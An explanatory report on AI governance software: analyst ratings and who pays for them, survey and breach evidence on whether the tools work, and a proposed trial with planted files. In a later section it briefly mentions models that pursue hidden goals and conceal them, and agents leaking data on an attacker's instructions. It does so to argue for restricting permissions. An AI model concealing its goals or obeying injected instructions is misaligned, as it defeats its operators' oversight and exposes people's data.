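Spotlight's *The Forrester Wave™: AI Governance Solutions, Q3 2025* gives reasons for two of the gaps. It reports that OneTrust fell short of Forrester's thresholds for mindshare and product completeness, and that ModelOp fell short on mindshare and market presence. It also names Credo AI and IBM as the only Leaders. Collibra, which sells data governance software, and Monitaur have both announced that they were Strong Performers. That leaves six of the ten vendors. Securiti could be among them, but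 it usually publicizes good ratings and doesn't appear to have publicized one here.

#### Why Gartner may have left Securiti out

Gartner found more than 100 vendors that advertise AI governance features. Monitaur's *Visionary. Customer Favorite. Leader* says that only 13 companies in the world met Gartner's entry conditions but doesn't explain the conditions, which are in the paid report. Gartner also gave honorable mentions to vendors outside the 13. Trustible (2026), a start-up that sells AI governance software, announced that it received one. Securiti seems not to have announced any.

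The most likely explanation is Gartner's definition of the market. The list includes Credo AI, OneTrust and IBM, whose products start from policies and assessments, but not BigID, Varonis, Cyera, Wiz, Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft or Rubrik, whose products start from data, cloud systems or an existing suite. Gartner's 13 scored capabilities include approval workflows, an audit trail, reports on AI usage and a measure of the value a company gets from AI. Compliance offices need these more than security teams do.

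Credo AI's *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant* presents the result as proof that AI governance and AI security are different disciplines with different owners. That boundary benefits Credo AI because it keeps much larger security companies out of its market. But Gartner doesn't strictly separate the two. Its companion report scores products for four uses, including AI security, in which Airia came first.

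Gartner's definition doesn't fully explain why Securiti was left off the list. Securiti advertises the runtime enforcement, data mapping and evidence collection that Gartner requires, and Credo AI was included even though some enforcement features on its main platform were still marked "planned". Securiti may have missed a threshold for customers or revenue from AI governance alone, which would be hard to separate from its other sales. Its change of owner six months earlier may also have mattered.

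### What the ratings can tell a buyer

IBM has the most consistent ratings. A third firm, IDC, also named it a Leader in a 2025 assessment. When firms with different methods agree, the rating is less likely to depend on one analyst's choice of criteria.

Credo AI's ratings are harder to interpret. In the Forrester report, as quoted in a Credo AI press release, analyst Michele Goetz wrote that the company had the highest adoption rate among large global enterprises. About nine months later, Gartner placed it below OneTrust on ability to execute, which usually includes the strength of the business. The market may have changed in that time, or the firms may have asked about different things. Credo AI is a small company, so analysts who weigh financial strength will mark it down however good its software is.

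Forrester's assessment of OneTrust depended heavily on the market. Forrester judged OneTrust's product too incomplete for the AI governance comparison in the third quarter of 2025. In the next quarter's privacy comparison, it gave the product the highest possible score on seven of eight criteria related to AI. Both judgments can be right, because a product that handles AI well for a privacy office may lack what a team that builds models needs.

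A vendor's place on the Magic Quadrant can also differ from its product's score. Holistic AI is not a Leader, yet it ranked first for risk and compliance in the companion report, ahead of all three Leaders. Holistic AI reports its score as 3.90 out of 5, so even the best product for that use had considerable room for improvement. Holistic AI also quotes Gartner as warning that "few products meet the comprehensive needs" of large companies' AI governance teams.

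A company that wants to keep its internal AI assistant away from its salary file would do better to start with the GigaOm scores than with Gartner's chart, because GigaOm set out to compare how well products find exposed data. A bank that must document 400 models for its regulator should start with Gartner's chart instead. Forrester calls one of its own reports "a starting point, not a verdict", and the GigaOm and Gartner ratings are likewise a way to shorten the list of products to test.

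### Who pays the analysts

Analyst firms sell research and advice to companies that buy software, but they also sell subscriptions, advice and reprints to the vendors they rate. Critics argue that this gives the firms a reason to please their largest customers. Even if the analysts are honest, a vendor that pays for regular sessions with them can learn what they value and describe its product in those terms when the scoring begins. A start-up with 68 employees can afford fewer of these sessions than IBM can.

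Gartner replies that it produces its research "without input or influence from any third party", and publishes principles on independence. Forrester has a similar policy on objectivity. But outsiders can't verify either firm's independence, because they can't compare what each vendor paid with the rating it received.

ZL Technologies, which sells email archiving software, sued Gartner in 2009 after Gartner rated it a Niche Player. ZL argued that Gartner favored large vendors over better products. A federal court in California dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2011. The courts treated the rating as a legally protected opinion rather than a factual claim that ZL could prove false. The case ended before trial, so no court tested whether Gartner was biased.

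The ruling is somewhat at odds with how vendors use ratings. Most of the vendors' pages carry Gartner's standard disclaimer that its publications "should not be construed as statements of fact", but vendors present the ratings as proof of quality in headlines on the same pages. Trustible's first announcement, on 17 June, said its honorable mention "validates" what customers already knew, and quoted Gartner's description of the product. On 22 July Trustible (2026) reissued the announcement with "validates" changed to "reflects", "in our view" added and the description removed. Trustible gave no reason, but the changes would be consistent with a request from Gartner to distinguish its opinions from Trustible's.

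Reprints distort the public record even if every analyst is honest, because vendors pay to distribute reports that flatter them and have no reason to pay for others. The report that ranks Securiti first in DSPM is therefore free to read in full, with scores for all 25 vendors, while Securiti's absence from Gartner's list can be seen only in a summary that doesn't mention the company. Other publications profile a single company, such as Frost & Sullivan (2025), which praises Securiti's "Strong Best Practices Foundation". Airia lists 12 other Gartner publications under the heading "Consistently Recognized", but several are market guides, which describe a market and name some vendors without ranking them.

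## Whether governance software reduces AI risk

The analyst ratings compare products' features and customers' opinions of them. They don't show whether a company that buys one later has fewer leaks or fewer harmful decisions by its AI systems. Evidence on that is thin, and much of it comes from firms that sell governance software or advice about it.

### The case for the software

A company can't control an AI system it doesn't know it has, or protect pay data it has forgotten. In the salary example, a scan would probably have found the open folder and the service account's broad access, and withdrawing one permission would have removed most of the danger. An administrator could check one folder by hand, but checking ten million files requires software.

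The most direct evidence that the software helps comes from Gartner, which surveyed 360 organizations in the second quarter of 2025. Those with an AI governance platform were 3.4 times more likely to achieve "high effectiveness" in AI governance than those without one. Gartner's February release doesn't define high effectiveness or give the two underlying rates, which could be 17% and 5%, or 85% and 25%. It also doesn't mention any outside check on the answers, so the organizations probably rated themselves.

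Even honest and accurate answers wouldn't show that the platforms caused the difference. Suppose that a platform has no effect at all, and that what matters is having a team of people who work on AI governance. Companies with such a team are also much more likely to buy a platform. An invented survey of 360 companies might then look like this, with each cell showing how many rate their governance as highly effective:

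| | Own a platform | No platform |
|---|---|---|
| Have a governance team | 70 of 100 | 14 of 20 |
| No governance team | 4 of 40 | 20 of 200 |
| All companies | 74 of 140 (53%) | 34 of 220 (15%) |

Among companies with a team, 70% report high effectiveness whether or not they have a platform. Among companies without a team, 10% do, again with or without a platform. Yet platform owners as a whole are 3.4 times more likely to report high effectiveness. Effective governance could also lead companies to buy platforms, because a company that already has its AI systems in order will find a platform easier to justify and install. A manager who persuaded the board to pay for a platform is also a poor judge of whether it worked.

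### What companies that had breaches report

For IBM's yearly study of data breaches, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organizations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. According to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), more than 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and wrong cloud settings (27%). Data and cloud security products look for these faults.

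Unlisted AI systems are also a growing problem. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 43% of the organizations had a security incident involving AI tools staff used without approval, up from 20% a year earlier. Only 29% regularly audited for such tools.

According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of organizations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. The share was 97% in IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025). Across the whole 2026 sample, 40% of organizations used access controls on AI models and data.

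About 126 of the 602 organizations had an AI-related breach, and only about 10 of those had proper controls. If IBM defined controls the same way for the whole sample, about 241 organizations had them. The rate of AI-related breaches would then be roughly 4% with controls and 32% without.

The eightfold difference is notable but weaker evidence than it looks. IBM may have used different definitions for the two figures. A company that has just had a breach through an AI system is also likely to call its controls inadequate, even if it would have called them adequate a month earlier. Every organization in the sample had a breach of some kind, so the study can't show how often good controls prevent breaches altogether. Ponemon chose the sample by judgment instead of at random, and ComplexDiscovery notes that the study doesn't account for how mature each company's security program was.

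IBM's figures support restricting access to AI models through role-based permissions and a second login step. A governance platform can help with this, but many companies could set up these controls with login software they already own, so the figures don't show that a company needs to buy a platform.

The most expensive attacks also differ from the most common ones. Incidents of model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, cost $6.07 million on average, compared with $4.37 million for incidents that began with a compromised connection or plug-in. A data scan can help against inversion if it keeps sensitive records out of the training data, but once a model has learned those records, fixing folder permissions doesn't protect them from inversion.

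### Whether companies are buying paperwork

Critics of compliance software worry that it produces convincing records without reducing the underlying risk. Privacy software is the best precedent, because Securiti, OneTrust and BigID all started as privacy software companies.

The law professor Ari Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy staff and software vendors, and concluded in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that "mere symbols of compliance are standing in for real privacy protections". He applied a theory that the sociologist Lauren Edelman had developed from workplace discrimination law. In this theory, compliance staff decide what a vague law requires, and they tend to focus on protecting the company from lawsuits and fines. They write policies, checklists and training courses for that purpose, and judges and regulators come to accept the policies and checklists as proof that the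 company obeys the law.

In one of Waldman's examples, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered an outside assessment of Google's privacy program. The assessor concluded that Google had a process for identifying privacy risks, and cited Google's own answers as evidence. A manager's attestation in Securiti's software has the same weakness, because it is also the company's own statement about itself.

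Waldman also criticized the vendors, reporting in ProMarket that almost 72% of them had at some point presented their products as achieving general compliance with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Most products addressed two or three of its many requirements at best. But he accepted that vendors can help companies that lack expertise, and that checklists can work where staff take them seriously. His interviews are good evidence of how paperwork replaces protection, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

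#### Consent pop-ups as a test case

Cookie consent pop-ups allow a more direct test, because anyone can inspect them. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular UK websites that used pop-ups from five leading vendors. Only 11.8% of the sites met three minimum conditions based on EU law: visitors had to agree by a clear action, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Of the 165 sites that used OneTrust, 3 met all three conditions.

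Those three sites show that OneTrust's software could produce a pop-up that met the conditions. Nouwens and colleagues couldn't tell whether the other customers had chosen bad settings, followed the vendor's encouragement or failed to update an old version.

Newer measurements are more favorable to the software. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, used web archives to follow 11,364 European websites from 2018 to 2024. By 2024, 49% of the OneTrust banners they detected had a reject option, compared with 27% of banners that didn't come from a vendor. This test is looser than the one from 2020 because the option could be several clicks away, so the 49% doesn't show how much OneTrust has improved since then. The gap between OneTrust and non-vendor banners may also exist because companies that pay for OneTrust care more about the law.

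The timing suggests that outside pressure caused much of the improvement. In May 2021 the campaign group noyb filed complaints against 500 websites that used OneTrust, and by August 42% of them had fixed the problems. The share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. Dimova and colleagues attribute the change to website owners responding to legal threats, and found little sign that vendors pushed customers to comply. The customers already had the software, and the threat of a penalty gave them a reason to change its settings.

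Offering a reject button does not guarantee that tracking stops. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 popular websites from California addresses in late 2025 and counted tracking pixels, tiny images that report a visit to an advertiser. Among sites that supported the advertising industry's standards for passing on visitors' choices, 5–7% stopped loading the pixels entirely after an opt-out, while 29–38% loaded as many as before or more. Opting out through the vendor's consent tool reduced advertisers' cookies more than a general opt-out signal from the browser did, so the tools had some effect. But 82.7% of the advertisers never received the standard message that records a visitor's choice.

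Some of this tracking may be legal, because California lets websites share data with contractors even after an opt-out. Even so, AI governance has the same problem, because a rule in one system has no effect until the other systems, such as the assistant's search index in the salary example, receive it and act on it.

#### The allegations against Delve

A more serious problem is that the evidence may be false. In March 2026 former customers of Delve, a start-up that automates security compliance, accused it of inventing evidence. Writing anonymously as DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, they alleged that the company also wrote conclusions for auditors who approved reports without checking them. These included SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's security controls. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group said that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined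 were nearly identical apart from the customer's name and logo.

Delve denied fabricating reports, and its chief executive called the allegations misleading. DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026) reports that a Delve employee later gave the group internal screenshots and videos. If the allegations are true, they may harm both Delve's customers and the people who trusted those customers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on flawed certifications may be liable.

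Delve's main business is security certification, and the allegations don't concern any of the AI governance vendors. But those vendors' customers also want to pass audits quickly and cheaply, so the vendors have an incentive to make passing easy.

The paperwork objection is strongest against software that only stores forms and attestations. It is weaker against software that withdraws a permission, because an auditor can test the change by logging in as an ordinary employee and trying to open the salary file. Records are still useful because they show who approved a system and whom to ask when it fails. Gartner also projects that effective governance technology could cut regulatory expenses by 20%, though that saving wouldn't make anyone's data safer.

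### Why nobody knows how well it works

Researchers have rarely measured whether tools for responsible AI change what companies do. In *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) reviewed 37 publications that discussed evaluations of such tools. Most of the evaluations measured whether people found a tool usable, and few measured whether it changed the AI systems they built.

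For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale and colleagues (2025) interviewed 35 auditors and surveyed 435 tools for auditing AI. Many of the tools helped to set standards or evaluate a system, but auditors had much less help with discovering harms or getting anyone to act on the results.

This lack of evidence doesn't mean that the software fails. Consent pop-ups are on public websites, so researchers can test thousands of them without permission. But an AI assistant and the files it uses are inside a company, which has little reason to report its leaks. Vendors could still measure much more than they do, starting with classification.

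#### What a 95% detection rate means

Suppose a company has 10 million files, of which 1% are sensitive. Its classifier finds 95% of the sensitive files and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Sensitive | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95,000 | 198,000 |
| Not flagged | 5,000 | 9,702,000 |

Only about a third of the 293,000 flags are correct, because harmless files so outnumber sensitive ones that wrongly flagging 2% of them produces 198,000 false flags. At one minute per flag, checking them all would take one person nearly three years. If the company automatically restricts every flagged file, staff lose access to 198,000 harmless files that they may need. Cutting the error rate on harmless files from 2% to 0.2% would make 83% of the flags correct, so a buyer should ask for this error rate as well as the detection rate.

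The classifier would still be very useful. If all 100,000 sensitive files were open to everyone and the company acted on every correct flag, only 5,000 would stay exposed. But an AI assistant can search all 5,000 in seconds, and those files are likely to include ones that are hard to classify, such as photographed payslips.

The company would also struggle to find out how many sensitive files the classifier had missed, because only about one unflagged file in 1,900 is sensitive. If an auditor checked 1,000 unflagged files at random, there would be a 60% chance of finding no sensitive ones, and the company might conclude that the classifier had missed nothing.

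Prompt filters involve a similar trade-off between misses and false alarms.

### Risks outside the software's scope

Governance software deals with a company's own use of AI. "Approved" in a company's AI inventory means only that someone accepted the model for a particular job. The software doesn't test whether a frontier model (one of the most capable) could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend and may conceal them. Those tests need specialist staff and close access to the model, so AI developers and outside evaluators do most of them. Some governance products check models for bias or vulnerability to manipulation, but a model could pass those checks and still be misaligned or able to help someone make a biological weapon.

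Vendors can fairly reply that a customer can limit the damage a model does without understanding the model. An agent that can read only three folders can leak only their contents, whether through a mistake, an attacker's instructions or a hidden goal. This is a good reason to restrict permissions even for a model that has passed every safety test.

The protection is weakest where the job requires access. A payroll agent has to change payroll records, so an access rule can't stop it from changing them wrongly. A runtime check might catch a 400% raise but would probably miss forty raises of 2%.

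The software also doesn't list the AI systems that attackers use. IBM found that one in four malicious breaches involved attackers' use of AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware. These breaches cost about $6 million on average, compared with $5 million for malicious breaches without AI (Joos, 2026, *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*). Tighter permissions would help here too, because an intruder who tricks an employee into giving up a password could open fewer folders, but they wouldn't help the employee recognize a fake video call from the finance director.

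Companies may overlook this limit when they buy. In a follow-up survey in May, IBM found that 85% of surveyed organizations that knew of recent reports about highly advanced models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, planned to spend more on security. An AI inventory would be a poor use of that money if their main worry is an attacker with a better model.

### A study that could measure an effect

A trial of the software that counted real breaches would need too many companies. If 2% of companies had an AI-related breach each year and the software halved that rate, a one-year trial would need about 2,300 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could measure the effect much sooner by counting leaks of planted files.

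A large company with an internal AI assistant and 60 departments could assign 20 departments at random to each of three groups:

- Departments in the first group carry on as before.
- In the second group, the software scans files and reports problems, but people have to fix them.
- In the third group, the software also restricts access and filters what the assistant retrieves.

In each department, independent testers would first plant 50 fake sensitive files, such as salary lists and medical notes about invented people. Some would be tidy spreadsheets and others photographs or badly labeled tables. The testers would give the files the same permissions as real files nearby and tell neither the vendor nor the departments which files were fake.

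Three months later, testers with ordinary staff logins would question the assistant directly and indirectly. The main result would be the share of planted files from which they extracted a secret. Because software that locked every file would get a perfect score on this measure, the testers would also ask legitimate questions and count how many the software blocked, and the company would record complaints about lost access.

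Files in one department tend to have similar permissions, so 1,000 planted files per group might provide only as much information as 290 unrelated ones. That would still be enough to detect a fall in successful leaks from 40% to 25%, but probably not a fall from 40% to 35%.

Comparing the first two groups would test the paperwork objection. The second group would leak less than the first if the reports led people to close folders, and about as much if managers filed the reports and did nothing.

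The testers could also check the AI inventory. With the company's permission, they could sign up for 20 outside AI services, half through the company's login system and half by credit card, and count how many the software listed.

One company's results might not hold elsewhere, especially if its files were unusually tidy, so several companies would need to repeat the trial and agree beforehand to publish the results. Securiti sells its reporting and remediation packages separately, which would make the second and third groups fairly easy to set up during a pilot. Someone other than the vendor should plant the files and count the leaks.
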